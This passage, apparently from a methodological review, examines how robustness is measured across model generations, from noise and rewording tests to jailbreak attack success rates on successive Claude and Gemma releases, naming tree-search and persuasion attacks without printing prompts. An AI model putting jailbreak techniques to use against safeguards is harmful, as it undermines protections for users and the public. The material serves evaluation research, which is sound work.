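| Clean score | 86.0% | 83.4% |
| Score under noise | 70.9% | 63.7% |
| Points lost | 15.1 | 19.6 |
| Share lost | 18% | 24% |
| Rank | 129th to 208th | 412th to 437th |
| Rank difference | +79 | +25 |

Of the two models trained with the same recipe, the one with larger patches lost more accuracy, whether measured in percentage points, as a share of its starting accuracy, in log-odds or by growth in errors. Yet its rank difference makes it look more robust. Rank difference compares each model with more than a thousand others that were not trained with that recipe.

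This weakens the paper's conclusion that larger patches make transformers more robust to noise. In every pair of models in its main table that differ only in patch size, the model with smaller patches scored higher both with and without noise. The model with larger patches lost fewer points to noise in some pairs and more in others.

The evidence on image resolution is stronger. The 224-pixel version of one transformer fell from 81.8% to 60.9%, while the 384-pixel version started higher, at 84.2%, and fell further, to 54.9%. In nine of the 12 pairs that differ only in resolution, the model that started higher ended lower.

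Kim and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 from scratch, with five random seeds per version. In one experiment, they had an early layer merge neighbouring values by averaging them instead of taking the largest. Averaging lets random errors cancel, whereas taking the largest value favours those that noise has pushed up. The score under noise rose from 27.3% to 43.1% on photographs of aircraft, but only from 26.1% to 26.8% on birds, which is within the variation between runs. The table for this experiment gives only scores under noise, so it shows which version does better in noise but not how much noise lowered either version's score.

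Differences in preprocessing can also look like effects of architecture. CLIP transformers did worse under noise than other transformers of almost the same design. Kim and colleagues traced much of the difference to a preprocessing step that divides pixel values by a constant. CLIP's constants are about 0.26 and those of the other transformers are 0.5, so the same noise is almost twice as large when it reaches a CLIP network. When they fine-tuned one CLIP model on photographs of pets using constants of 0.5, its score under noise rose from 76.3% to 87.2%, while its clean score rose by only 1.4 points.

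### Crediting architecture from relative drops

*Adversarial Robustness in Smishing Detection* (Chiuseni, Bahizire and colleagues, 2026) attributes differences in degradation to architecture on weaker evidence. It compares five detectors of smishing, which is fraud by text message, on English and Swahili messages. Random Forest and XGBoost combine many decision trees and classify a message by the words and short phrases it contains. The third detector is a small neural network that takes whole words as input, and the other two, mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa, are transformers.

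The score was F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of malicious messages a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The attacks changed letters (using lookalikes or misspellings), moved spaces and punctuation (a structural attack), or translated key phrases, each at three strengths. Chiuseni and colleagues compared the detectors by relative drop, the loss in F1 divided by the clean F1, arguing that this separates a design's fragility from its baseline ability. The method works only if the attack removes a fixed share of every model's score.

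At their worst, the three older designs lost between 72% and 99% of their F1, while the transformers lost 32% and 35%. The two groups faced different attacks, although the paper describes the gap as an architectural boundary. A language model with no knowledge of the detector rewrote the messages used against the older designs, while the attack on the transformers changed only the three, six or ten tokens that received the most attention from the detector. The second attack is better targeted but can change less of the message, so it is unclear which group had the harder test.

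The closest thing to an equal test is a preliminary experiment in which the untargeted attacks lowered the transformers' F1 by less than 3%. This suggests that the transformers really were much harder to fool, but it doesn't show that their architecture was the reason. They had already been trained on large amounts of text in many languages, while the decision trees' vocabulary came only from the study's own messages. Chiuseni and colleagues cite this earlier training as part of the reason the transformers resisted translated phrases.

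The test set was also small. Only 356 of the study's 27,037 messages were malicious, and about 71 of those were in the test set. If there were exactly 71, the clean F1 scores of 0.943 for mBERT and 0.957 for XLM-RoBERTa could mean that both models detected 66 of them, with three false alarms from mBERT and one from XLM-RoBERTa. The baselines would then differ by two messages.

The paper's comparison of the two groups gives a p-value of 0.0024, but it treats 15 combinations of detector and attack as independent observations when they come from only five detectors and the same small set of malicious messages. Even a valid test would show only that the groups differ, not that architecture is the reason, because the groups also differ in training.

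Under the strongest structural attack, the two tree-based detectors also rank differently by absolute and relative drop. Random Forest fell from an F1 of 0.941 to 0.100 and XGBoost from 0.895 to 0.077. Random Forest lost more in absolute terms (0.84 against 0.82) but a smaller share of its original score (89% against 91%). The paper describes XGBoost as the more affected, which is true only of the relative drop. With so few malicious messages, neither difference is large enough to rank the detectors.

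### When the ranking depends on attack strength

The two transformers show a different kind of reversal, which doesn't come from the choice of measure. These are their results when the attack altered characters.

| Attack strength | mBERT, F1 | XLM-RoBERTa, F1 | mBERT, relative drop | XLM-RoBERTa, relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.943 | 0.957 | | |
| Weak | 0.898 | 0.950 | 4.8% | 0.7% |
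| Medium | 0.892 | 0.918 | 5.4% | 4.0% |
| Strong | 0.800 | 0.734 | 15.2% | 23.3% |

XLM-RoBERTa degrades less under weak and medium attacks and more under strong ones, so which model appears more robust depends on the attack strength tested. The models' F1 scores also change order, so this is another crossing.

Averaging over attack strengths hides that one model is more robust to weak attacks and the other to strong ones. The mean relative drop is 8.4% for mBERT and 9.3% for XLM-RoBERTa, so the two look about equally robust. Which result matters depends on how much of a message a fraudster can change before the victim stops understanding it or becomes suspicious.

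XLM-RoBERTa was also ahead at the lowest strength and behind at the highest under the structural and translation attacks. The agreement among the three attacks is weaker evidence than three separate studies would be, because some of the gaps are small and all three attacks used the same limited set of malicious messages.

Chiuseni and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that XLM-RoBERTa concentrates its attention on fewer tokens, so an attacker who finds those tokens does more damage. Attention may also identify the important tokens better in XLM-RoBERTa than in mBERT, which would make the attack better suited to XLM-RoBERTa. The team plans to compare the attack with one that changes random tokens, which would help check how well attention identifies the tokens that matter.

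### Matching models on their clean scores

Bai and colleagues avoided much of the dispute over measures by comparing models with nearly equal baselines. The measures agree in that case, and researchers don't have to decide how large a drop to expect from a model that starts higher.

But the method used to equalise the scores can introduce a bias. In the running example, a tester could stop training the newer model when it reaches 60%, the older model's clean score. This would compare an unfinished model with a finished one, and the tester couldn't tell in advance which one the comparison favoured. The unfinished model might be easier to attack because it gets many answers right by only a small margin. Or it might be harder to attack, since Andreassen and colleagues found that effective robustness on new photographs peaked partway through fine-tuning.

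If the newer architecture learns more from the same training, stopping early also removes that advantage. The comparison can still show how the two designs behave at a score of 60%, but a buyer will receive the fully trained version, which scores 90%.

Choosing existing models with matching scores avoids stopping training early but brings back regression to the mean. Suppose that models in an older line average 70% and those in a newer line 80%, and a tester picks one from each that scored 75%. On fresh questions, the older model's score will tend to fall towards 70% and the newer one's to rise towards 80%. If the tester attacks the models on those questions without measuring their clean scores again, the older model will seem to lose more than it does.

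Bai and colleagues' match had the first of these problems. They trained both networks for 100 epochs, which is usual for ResNet-50, but DeiT-S normally trains for 300. They also left out three of DeiT-S's usual training techniques. When they trained both networks for 300 epochs, DeiT-S reached 79.9% accuracy on clean images and ResNet-50 reached 78.1%, so the baselines no longer matched.

Replacing ResNet-50 with ResNet-101 restored the match in accuracy, although ResNet-101, which scored 80.2%, has about twice as many parameters as DeiT-S. The transformer still did better on corrupted photographs, with an mCE of 42.8 against 45.8. Its lead on those images therefore does not depend on the shortened training, although the gap was 3 points, down from 9.9 in the first comparison. The attacks were not repeated after 300 epochs, so the tie under AutoAttack was shown only for the shorter training.

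## Item-by-item tests of language models

A test score shows how many questions a model got right but not which ones. Suppose two models each fall from 80% to 75% when a tester rewords a test of 100 questions. The first model gets five questions wrong that it previously got right, and its other results stay the same. The second gets 15 wrong that it previously got right, and ten right that it previously got wrong. Any robustness measure calculated only from these scores would be the same for both models, although rewording changed five results for the first and 25 for the second.

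### Lost and gained answers

A tester who keeps the result for every question can split the drop into lost answers, which were right before the change and wrong after it, and gained answers, which went the other way:

absolute drop = lost answers − gained answers

loss rate = lost answers / questions answered correctly before the change

The loss rates in the example are 5/80 (about 6%) and 15/80 (about 19%). The relative drop is about 6% for both models because it uses the net drop. It equals the loss rate only when a model gains no correct answers.

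The loss rate is an attack success rate counted over the questions a model initially got right. *A Survey on Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2023) gives formulas for both the attack success rate and the relative drop. Taken literally, the attack success formula divides by zero on every question the model initially got wrong, so readers have to work out the intended meaning.

If a test has several altered versions of each question, the tester must also decide whether one wrong answer is enough to fail the model on that question. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) tested whether models could predict the output of 684 short programs, each with its original input and ten altered ones. GPT-5.2 was right on 99% of the original inputs, but it was right on every input for only 56% of the programs. The 56% figure could be that low even if few answers were wrong. If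 the model had missed just one altered input for each of the other programs, it would still have been right on almost 96% of the altered inputs.

### When the newer model has harder questions to lose

In another invented example, a newer model loses more correct answers overall than its predecessor but fewer on the questions both models solved. The older model solves 60 of 100 test questions. The newer model solves the same 60 and 30 harder ones. An attack then makes some of these answers wrong, and neither model gains any correct answers.

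| Questions | Older model loses | Newer model loses |
|---|---|---|
| 60 that both models solve | 12 (20%) | 9 (15%) |
| 30 harder ones that only the newer model solves | none to lose | 12 (40%) |
| All questions solved without attack | 12 of 60 (20%) | 21 of 90 (23%) |

The newer model's accuracy drops more under attack, in both absolute and relative terms. But on the shared-correct items, the questions both models answer correctly without attack, it loses fewer answers than the older model. Its overall loss rate is higher only because a third of its correct answers are to 30 harder questions, where it is less robust. The older model gets those questions wrong even without attack, so it has no correct answers there to lose, while the newer model still solves 18 of them under attack.

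Real models seem to lose their less secure answers more often. Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, measured a model's confidence by the average probability it gave to the words of its original answer. Rewording a problem turned 38% of the right answers wrong in the least confident group and 18.5% in the most confident.

Comparing only shared-correct items removes this effect, but those items are easy, since they exclude the questions the older model got wrong, and a buyer may want the newer model for harder questions. The newer model may also be more likely to answer the easy questions correctly, a difference that is hard to see when both scores are near 100%. If the older model had a 96.7% chance of getting each shared question right and the newer one 97.7%, an attack that lowered both models' log-odds by 2 would reduce those chances to 80% and 85%. An attack that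 affected both models equally could therefore produce the example's loss rates of 20% and 15%.

### Questions answered correctly by luck

A model gets some answers right by luck, and a single run doesn't show which ones. Suppose the older model reliably answers 52 of 100 multiple-choice questions correctly and picks at random among four options on the other 48. It gets 12 of those right, for a score of 64%. A tester then rewords every question without changing its meaning, and the model picks at random again on the same 48. On average, it keeps only three of its 12 lucky answers and gains nine new ones. Its score is still 64%, but it has lost nine of its original 64 right answers, a loss rate of 14%.

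A newer model that knows 88 answers and guesses the other 12 would score 91% and have a loss rate of about 2.5%. Neither model is sensitive to wording, but the older, weaker one looks several times as fragile. Using only the items both models answered correctly doesn't solve this, because those items will include some of the older model's lucky guesses.

The remedy is to choose the questions on one run and measure the baseline on another. In the example, the tester would select the 64 questions that the older model got right, then ask them again without an attack. The model would get about 55 right, and the tester would measure the attack's effect from that score. Repeating the same prompt may not be enough, because testers often set a model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its word choice, to zero. The model then tends to repeat the same lucky answer until the wording changes.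 The tester could avoid this by using one harmless wording to select the questions and another to measure the baseline.

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) acknowledge a related problem in *Brittlebench*. They ran each version of each question once, so they could not separate chance variation from the effect of rewording, and they treat their estimate of that effect as an upper bound.

### The performance drop rate

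Much of this literature adopted the relative drop in the form of the performance drop rate, or PDR. *PromptRobust*, a benchmark that Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) first called PromptBench, introduced PDR to compare attacks on prompts. They altered the instruction that tells a model what to do with each question, using typos, synonyms, irrelevant sentences and phrasing translated from other languages. One altered instruction could affect a whole dataset, so they calculated PDR from a model's total scores on each dataset.

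Zhu and colleagues measured the drop in performance as a fraction of the original score, rather than in absolute terms, because their tasks used different scoring systems and the models had different baselines. Averaged over seven attacks and 13 datasets, this performance drop rate (PDR) was 0.18 for ChatGPT and 0.08 for GPT-4.

That comparison was not a fair test of two generations, because Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-4 with prompts they had found by attacking ChatGPT. Attacking GPT-4 directly would have cost too much, and they warn that using ChatGPT's prompts might explain GPT-4's better result. Their data on other models support the warning. Prompts made for ChatGPT cut the scores of two older models, T5-large and UL2, by only about 3% and 2% on average, whereas attacks developed against those models cut them by 13% and 8%. GPT-4's 8% loss on prompts made for ChatGPT is therefore not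 evidence that it is unusually robust.

PDR can also distort averages when scores rise. Under one attack transferred from T5-large, Vicuna, another language model, had an average PDR of −1.39 with a standard deviation of 5.67. A few large gains from low baselines can produce such a figure. If a model's score rises from 5% to 50%, its PDR is −9, and offsetting that would take nine complete collapses, each with a PDR of 1.

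Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models*, criticise PDR for treating gains and losses asymmetrically. A rise from 0.1 to 0.8 has a PDR of −700%, but the reverse fall has a PDR of 87.5%. They also object to averaging PDR over individual questions. If a model gets the original question wrong but some reworded versions right, the formula divides by zero, and researchers drop the question. The average therefore includes answers lost through rewording but not answers gained. Questions that the model gets wrong in every version stay in the average with a drop of zero, which counts as stability.

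The two objections apply to different uses of the measure. Zhu and colleagues' formula divides totals, so it is undefined only if a model gets every original question wrong. When each original answer is scored as right or wrong, a question's PDR cannot be negative, so the −700% case arises only with fractional scores, such as averages over a dataset.

### Signed and unsigned change

Ackerman and colleagues instead propose Cohen's h, the arcsine measure described earlier, divided by π so that it runs from −1 to 1. A negative value means the model did worse on the reworded versions. The measure is symmetric, so the fall from 0.8 to 0.1 gives −0.5 and the reverse gives 0.5. It is also defined when the first answer was wrong.

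The effect of rewording a question is the share of reworded versions a model gets right minus its score on the original, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. There are two ways to average this difference over questions. Suppose a model gets one question right and another wrong, then gets half of the reworded versions of each right. The differences are −0.5 and 0.5. The signed average is zero, as if rewording had no effect, while the unsigned average, which ignores the minus sign, is 0.5. The signed average shows whether rewording makes a model worse overall, and the unsigned average shows how much its results change in either direction.

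The difference was large on PopQA, a set of about 14,000 factual questions that Ackerman and colleagues expanded with typos, changes of case and paraphrases.

| Model | Original score | Reworded score | Signed change | Unsigned change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XXL | 13% | 13% | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Llama 2 Chat (13B) | 29% | 27% | −0.03 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 37% | 33% | −0.04 | 0.15 |

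Flan-T5-XXL had no net change in score and the smallest unsigned change of the three models, but it got 87% of the original questions wrong, and a question it gets wrong in every wording adds nothing to either average. Dividing the unsigned change by the original score gives 0.46 for Flan-T5-XXL and 0.41 for Llama 3, so Flan-T5-XXL no longer looks steadier. This correction is rough because some of the change comes from answers that changed from wrong to right. Flan-T5-XXL was also slightly steadier on BoolQ, a reading test on which both models scored about 90%, so its low original score may not fully explain its small unsigned change.

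The same problem affects the comparison between the two Llama generations, since Llama 3 started with more correct answers on PopQA and so could lose more. A test of recognising abusive statements gives a fairer comparison because the models' clean scores were almost equal, at 81% for Llama 2 and 80% for Llama 3. Llama 3 was steadier on this test, with an unsigned change of 0.07 compared with 0.16 for Llama 2. But it also had more than five times as many parameters, so the result is weak evidence about its design.

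### Rewording in both directions

Thakur and colleagues counted lost and gained answers on a larger scale. They took 500 problems each from GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) and MATH-Hard. One language model reworded the problems, a second checked that the correct answer had not changed, and a third graded the answers of the eight models being tested. Each problem had about 20 reworded versions on average.

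An answer counts as lost if a model got the original question right and any reworded version wrong, and as gained if it got the original wrong and any reworded version right. A model's worst-case score is its original score minus the lost answers, and its best-case score is its original score plus the gained ones. Across the 24 combinations of model and test, models lost an average of 46 points and gained an average of 29, so the average gap between worst-case and best-case scores was about 75 points.

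Thakur and colleagues conclude that the best models' scores depend most on wording. Their results on GSM8K show how much that conclusion depends on measuring the loss in points. The last column below gives the points lost divided by the original score.

| Model | Original score | Worst-case score | Points lost | Loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 56.8 | 60% |
| Phi-4 | 93.4% | 38.2% | 55.2 | 59% |
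| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.6% | 27.6% | 60.0 | 68% |
| Mistral-7B | 48.4% | 2.8% | 45.6 | 94% |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.0% | 4.4% | 43.6 | 91% |

GPT-OSS-20B's score fell by more points than Mistral-7B's, but Mistral-7B lost almost all of its correct answers. The strong models look more fragile when the drop is measured in points because they started with about twice as many correct answers.

The paper's main statistical evidence has the same problem. Across the 24 combinations, points lost minus points gained rose almost in a straight line with the original score (correlation 0.98). The line would be perfectly straight if all models lost the same share of their right answers and corrected the same share of their wrong ones, because strong models have more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to correct. The correlation therefore doesn't show that strong models are more sensitive to wording.

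The table includes models from two successive generations, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, and their ranking depends on both the test and the measure. On GSM8K, Qwen3 started much lower, so it lost fewer points but a larger share of its right answers. On MMLU, it started higher, at 72.0% against 68.0%, and lost less by both measures (51.0 points against 52.8, and 71% of its right answers against 78%).

The worst-case scores also depend heavily on the number of rewordings. A model with an independent 95% chance of answering each of 20 versions correctly would get all 20 right 36% of the time. In a subsampling test, one rewording per problem revealed 30% of the problems on which results changed, five revealed 74% and ten revealed 93%. Using more rewordings therefore makes the attack stronger, and loss rates from studies that used different numbers of rewordings are not comparable.

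Gains are similarly inflated. A model guessing independently among four options would get at least one of 20 versions right more than 99% of the time, so a gained answer is not necessarily the hidden capability that Thakur and colleagues describe. Best-case scores of 90% or more on MMLU are therefore weak evidence of what the models know.

The evidence about particular rewordings is stronger, because it doesn't require a model to stay correct through a whole series. Splitting a problem into a string of smaller questions made 49% of right answers wrong, while adding blank space did so for 12%. The most damaging kinds of rewording were largely the same across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.77. This suggests that much of the fragility depends on the kind of rewording, although models can still differ in how much accuracy they lose.

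No person checked whether the rewordings preserved the answers. The paper illustrates the most damaging kind of rewording with a problem about the total thickness of four books, but the shortened version it prints is a series of questions without the thicknesses. Phi-4 replied that it had insufficient information, which was correct if the full version also left out the thicknesses. When Thakur and colleagues used other language models to generate, check and mark the problems, the average loss fell from 46 points to as little as 34. The order of the eight models barely changed, so their ranking in points is more trustworthy than the size of the losses.

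### Brittleness as a share of variance

Romanou and colleagues also tested whether rewording changes a model's results on the same questions. They split the variance in right and wrong answers into a part due to differences between questions and a part due to different versions of one question. With p as the share of a question's versions that the model gets right,

brittleness = average of p(1 − p) / total variance

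Two models with the same average score of 80% can differ in brittleness, which is zero if the model gets 80% of the questions right in every version and always fails the rest, and 100% if it gets every question right in 80% of that question's versions. In the published results, brittleness was about 50% for most open-weight models and over 25% for the commercial ones, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

This measure has a baseline problem too. Suppose an older model always gets 60 of 100 questions right, always gets 30 wrong, and gets the other ten right half the time. Its brittleness is 11%. A newer model differs only in that it always gets those 30 questions right. Its brittleness is 53%, although the same ten questions are just as unstable. Getting the 30 questions right removes most of the variance between questions, so the unchanged instability makes up a larger share of the remaining variance.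 Romanou and colleagues notice a similar effect in tests that have become easy for current models.

Their comparison of Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3, each with 70 billion parameters, uses plain drops in points. They took the worst result within each of four groups of alterations, then averaged over six multiple-choice tests. The overall drop was 5.7 points for Llama 3.1 and 4.2 for Llama 3.3. Llama 3.3 did better in two of the groups, where a tester padded the prompt with extra characters (6.7 points against 10.5) or added material such as a persona (1.9 against 5.3). It did slightly worse in the other two, which covered typos and other changes to words (7.5 against 7.1) and paraphrases.

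### Successive generations on coding questions

In *TREAT*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict a program's output after one of four changes: restructuring the code and renaming its parts, adding misleading comments, adding misleading print statements, or adding a plausible but false hint. They report each loss as a percentage but don't say whether it is relative or absolute. The percentages match whole numbers of answers if the test had 208 questions and each loss is a share of the clean score, so the absolute drops can be calculated. The last three columns are averages over the four changes.

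| Model | Clean score | Altered score | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 66.3% | 58.1% | 8.3 points | 12.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 85.6% | 79.8% | 5.8 points | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 94.7% | 88.6% | 6.1 points | 6.5% |
| GPT-4o | 73.1% | 57.9% | 15.1 points | 20.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.8% | 60.8% | 18.0 points | 22.9% |
| GPT-5 | 99.5% | 99.5% | 0.0 points | 0.0% |

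By both measures, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost less than its predecessor and GPT-4.1 lost more than GPT-4o. Claude 4 lost more points than Claude 3.7 but a smaller share. The difference is tiny, with net losses over all four changes of 48 answers out of 832 for Claude 3.7 and 51 for Claude 4. The gap is much wider on the log-odds scale, where Claude 3.7 dropped by 0.41 and Claude 4 by 0.84, because a few extra errors change the log-odds a lot when a model's score is nearly perfect.

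These are net drops, so some gains and losses may have cancelled out. But GPT-5 got only one original question wrong, so under each change it could have gained at most one correct answer and lost at most two.

The settings also differed between generations. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 had thinking enabled, which lets a model work through a problem before answering, while the earlier models in the table answered directly. Across the whole study, the average relative drop was 4.6% for the seven models with thinking enabled and 21.5% for the nine without it. Thinking may account for GPT-5's advantage over GPT-4.1, so the comparison provides no clear evidence about architecture.

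### Successive generations of agents

*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested agents, which are models that use software tools for multi-step tasks. The study made 12 altered versions of each task by removing necessary information, adding irrelevant information or inserting errors in one of four places: the user's request, the written procedures, the context carried over from earlier work, or the tool descriptions. Toolathlon tests the use of software applications and marks each task as a success or failure. APEX-Agents tests professional work, such as consulting and law, and gives partial credit.

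| Test and model | Clean score | Altered score | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolathlon, Kimi-K2.6 | 24.0% | 16.4% | 7.6 points | 31.7% |
| Toolathlon, Kimi-K3 | 32.0% | 23.0% | 9.0 points | 28.1% |
| Toolathlon, GLM-5.1 | 24.0% | 18.7% | 5.3 points | 22.1% |
| Toolathlon, GLM-5.2 | 16.0% | 7.1% | 8.9 points | 55.6% |
| APEX-Agents, Kimi-K2.6 | 68.0% | 58.4% | 9.6 points | 14.1% |
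| APEX-Agents, Kimi-K3 | 40.0% | 39.0% | 1.0 point | 2.5% |
| APEX-Agents, GLM-5.1 | 56.0% | 33.3% | 22.7 points | 40.5% |
| APEX-Agents, GLM-5.2 | 72.0% | 52.3% | 19.7 points | 27.4% |

By both measures, GLM-5.2 lost less than its predecessor on APEX-Agents but more on Toolathlon, so neither generation is more robust in general. Kimi-K3 had the smallest relative drop of all ten models on APEX-Agents. But it scored only 40.0% on the unaltered tasks, while Kimi-K2.6 scored 58.4% even on the altered ones, so the older model is the better choice for that work.

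On the harder tasks, models seem to have rarely succeeded on an altered version after failing the original. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved seven of the 25 original Toolathlon tasks. Those seven have 84 altered versions, and Xu and colleagues found that the model failed 20 of them. The remaining 64 successes equal about 21% of all 300 altered versions. The model's published score on altered tasks was also about 21%, so it must have succeeded on almost no altered versions of the tasks it first failed. Guessing the right answer to a multiple-choice question is much easier than completing a long task by luck.

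The two measures disagree in Kimi's results on Toolathlon, where the newer model, Kimi-K3, lost more points than Kimi-K2.6 but a smaller share of its clean score. The disagreement depends on a single task. Each model attempted each of the 25 original tasks once, and the clean scores of 24% and 32% represent six and eight successes. If Kimi-K3 had solved seven original tasks, with the same results on the altered ones, it would have lost 5.0 points, or 18%, and looked more robust than Kimi-K2.6 by both measures. If it had solved nine, it would have lost 13.0 points, or 36%, and looked less robust by both.

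## Tests of successive released models

Attacks on successive releases of a language model can show which release is easier to attack, but not which of the developer's changes made it easier. Such tests usually report an attack success rate.

### Why an attack success rate needs a baseline

An attack success rate is a level, like an attacked score, so it does not show how much the attack added unless the tester also reports the rate without the attack. Suppose an older model fulfils 10% of a set of forbidden requests when a user simply asks and 25% under attack, while a newer model fulfils 2% and 20%. The newer model is safer under attack, but the attack raised its rate by 18 points, compared with 15 for the older model.

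The plain request also needs as many tries as the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a comparison of 17 jailbreak methods that gave each attack about 50 tries and each plain request one. They sent each plain request 50 times to Llama 2 7B, one of the safest models in that comparison, with the randomness of its word choice set high. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply was judged harmful. The best jailbreak had reached 88% under a similar judge, so it may have added little beyond the effect of repetition.

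A high baseline can also mean that the requests were not harmful. In the same comparison, models fulfilled between 31% and 52% of the plain requests, but some of these were for things the companies' policies do not forbid, such as tips on using adult dating apps.

### Three Claude releases

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested three Anthropic models (Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and the later point release Fable 5.1) on the same 7,826 harmful requests, using two kinds of attack. One was a tree search, in which an attacking model uses the target's replies to decide what to try next. The other was a single persuasion attempt without feedback. Five judge models from different companies reviewed the apparent successes, and Franco counted only those that at least four rated harmful.

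| Attack success rate | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Both together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

The combined failure rate fell by about half from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, then rose above its original level. That last rise can be described as 5.5 points, as a threefold increase in failures, or as a 5.6% fall in successful resistance, from 97.3% of attempts to 91.8%. All three descriptions compare rates under attack, and neither attack was a plain request, so they don't show how much the attacks raised any model's failure rate.

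Each model's rate is based on 15,652 attempts, with a whole tree search counted as one attempt however many messages it sends. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 also faced two further kinds of attack, including fixed disguises that succeeded in at most 0.17% of 46,956 attempts per model. Pooling all the attacks would lower Opus 4.8's rate to 2.0% and Fable 5's to 0.9%. Fable 5.1 never faced the disguises, so its rate would stay at 8.2% and look nine times as high as Fable 5's. Franco therefore compares the three models only on the attacks they all faced.

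However, Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after Fable 5 and used a newer attacking model, which may have been stronger. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have raised both success rates by a similar factor, but the rate for persuasion rose 18-fold and the rate for tree search less than twofold. Success on child-safety requests under tree search fell from 10.2% to 5.5%. These arguments are reasonable, but the newer attacker could be better specifically at persuasion. Franco considers the direction of the change established but its size uncertain, and notes that attacking Fable 5 again with the newer attacker would resolve this uncertainty.

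The ranking also depends partly on the judges. Fable 5 has the lowest rate however many judges must agree, but Opus 4.8, not Fable 5.1, has the highest if only one or two must. As the requirement rises from one judge to all five, Fable 5.1's rate goes from 2.2 to 5.0 times Fable 5's. Franco takes the rising ratio as a sign that the difference is real. This argument works only for ratios, because the gap in points narrows from 5.5 to 3.3.

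### Refusing more and resisting better

A model can have a low attack success rate because it often returns nothing, or because the replies it does return are seldom harmful. Franco separates the two:

attack success rate = share of attempts answered × share of answers that are harmful

An answer here is any reply that contains text, even a written refusal. The shares of attempts answered in the table below are calculated from Franco's other figures.

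| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search: attempts answered | 84% | 52% | 72% |
| Tree search: harmful answers | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Persuasion: attempts answered | 98% | 61% | 80% |
| Persuasion: harmful answers | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

Under tree search, Fable 5 did better than Opus 4.8 almost entirely because it more often returned nothing. When the two models did answer, they gave harmful answers at nearly the same rate. Under persuasion, Fable 5.1's answers were harmful almost 14 times as often as Fable 5's, which Franco considers a real loss of robustness.

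A weakness of the split is that each model's rate of harmful answers covers only the attempts that model answered. If Fable 5 returned nothing to the most suspicious requests, it answered a milder set than Opus 4.8 did, so their rates are not directly comparable. Comparing only the requests that all three models answered would help with persuasion, but less with tree search, which adapts its wording to each model.

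An empty reply prevents harm as well as a safe one does, but a model that often returns nothing may also fail to answer legitimate questions. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that researchers should always measure refusals of harmless requests together with safety.

### Four Gemma generations

One study, *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026), does include a baseline. Mitra attacked one model from each of four generations of Google's Gemma line, with 7 to 31 billion parameters. An automated search ran three times against each model and kept the highest-scoring attack of each kind. An attack succeeded if a judge model classified the reply as harmful and not a refusal. Mitra also sent each model 400 unaltered requests. The two rises in the table are calculated from the published rates.

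| | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success of plain requests | 5.2% | 5.2% | 11.3% | 4.6% |
| Success of attacks | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |
| Rise in points | 16.1 | 13.8 | 22.4 | 7.7 |
| Rise in log-odds | 1.60 | 1.45 | 1.38 | 1.07 |

Gemma 3 has the highest attack success rate and the largest rise, in percentage points, from its rate on plain requests. But in log-odds, the attacks raised its rate slightly less than Gemma 2's, so on that scale its higher rate on plain requests accounts for all of its decline from Gemma 2. The comparison is rough because the attack success rate is based on the attacks in the final collection, while the plain-request rate is based on a standard list of requests.

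Gemma 3 was the first generation to accept images as well as text, and Mitra suggests that the change in architecture may have disrupted its safety training. But Gemma 4 also accepts images and has the lowest rate of all. Mitra acknowledges that differences in training data, safety training or general ability could equally explain the result.

The success rates also depend on how success is defined. The first version of the paper counted every reply that was not a refusal as a success, which gave rates of 59%, 46%, 69% and 34%. The order of the generations is the same, but the rates are two to three times as high.

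### What three runs can establish

The three searches against Gemma 2 ended with success rates between 9.7% and 30.6%, and those against Gemma 3 with rates between 32.9% and 35.2%. Every search against Gemma 3 had a higher success rate than every search against Gemma 2, but the difference is not statistically significant by the usual standard.

Mitra used a permutation test, which measures how often chance alone would separate the results this well. If the two models were equally easy to attack, Gemma 3's three results would be equally likely to be any three of the six, which gives 20 possibilities. In two of these, one model's results are all higher than the other's. The lowest possible p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.10, and researchers usually require less than 0.05. With three runs per model, even a very large difference could not meet that threshold. Four runs each would allow a p-value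 of 2/70, or about 0.03, and Mitra recommends at least five. The first version of the paper gave p-values of 0.030 and 0.032, which Mitra now attributes to a software error.

Of the 400 plain requests, Gemma 3 fulfilled about 45 and Gemma 2 about 21, a gap of roughly three standard errors. This is fairly good evidence that Gemma 3 was more likely to fulfil harmful requests of this kind, but it doesn't show that Gemma 3 was worse at resisting attacks.

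### Old attacks against new models

Mitra also replayed each collection of attacks on the other three generations. Forward transfer means that attacks found against an older model work on a newer one, and a high rate would show that old weaknesses had survived. A low rate is harder to interpret, because the developer may have repaired the weaknesses or the attacks may have suited only the model they were made for.

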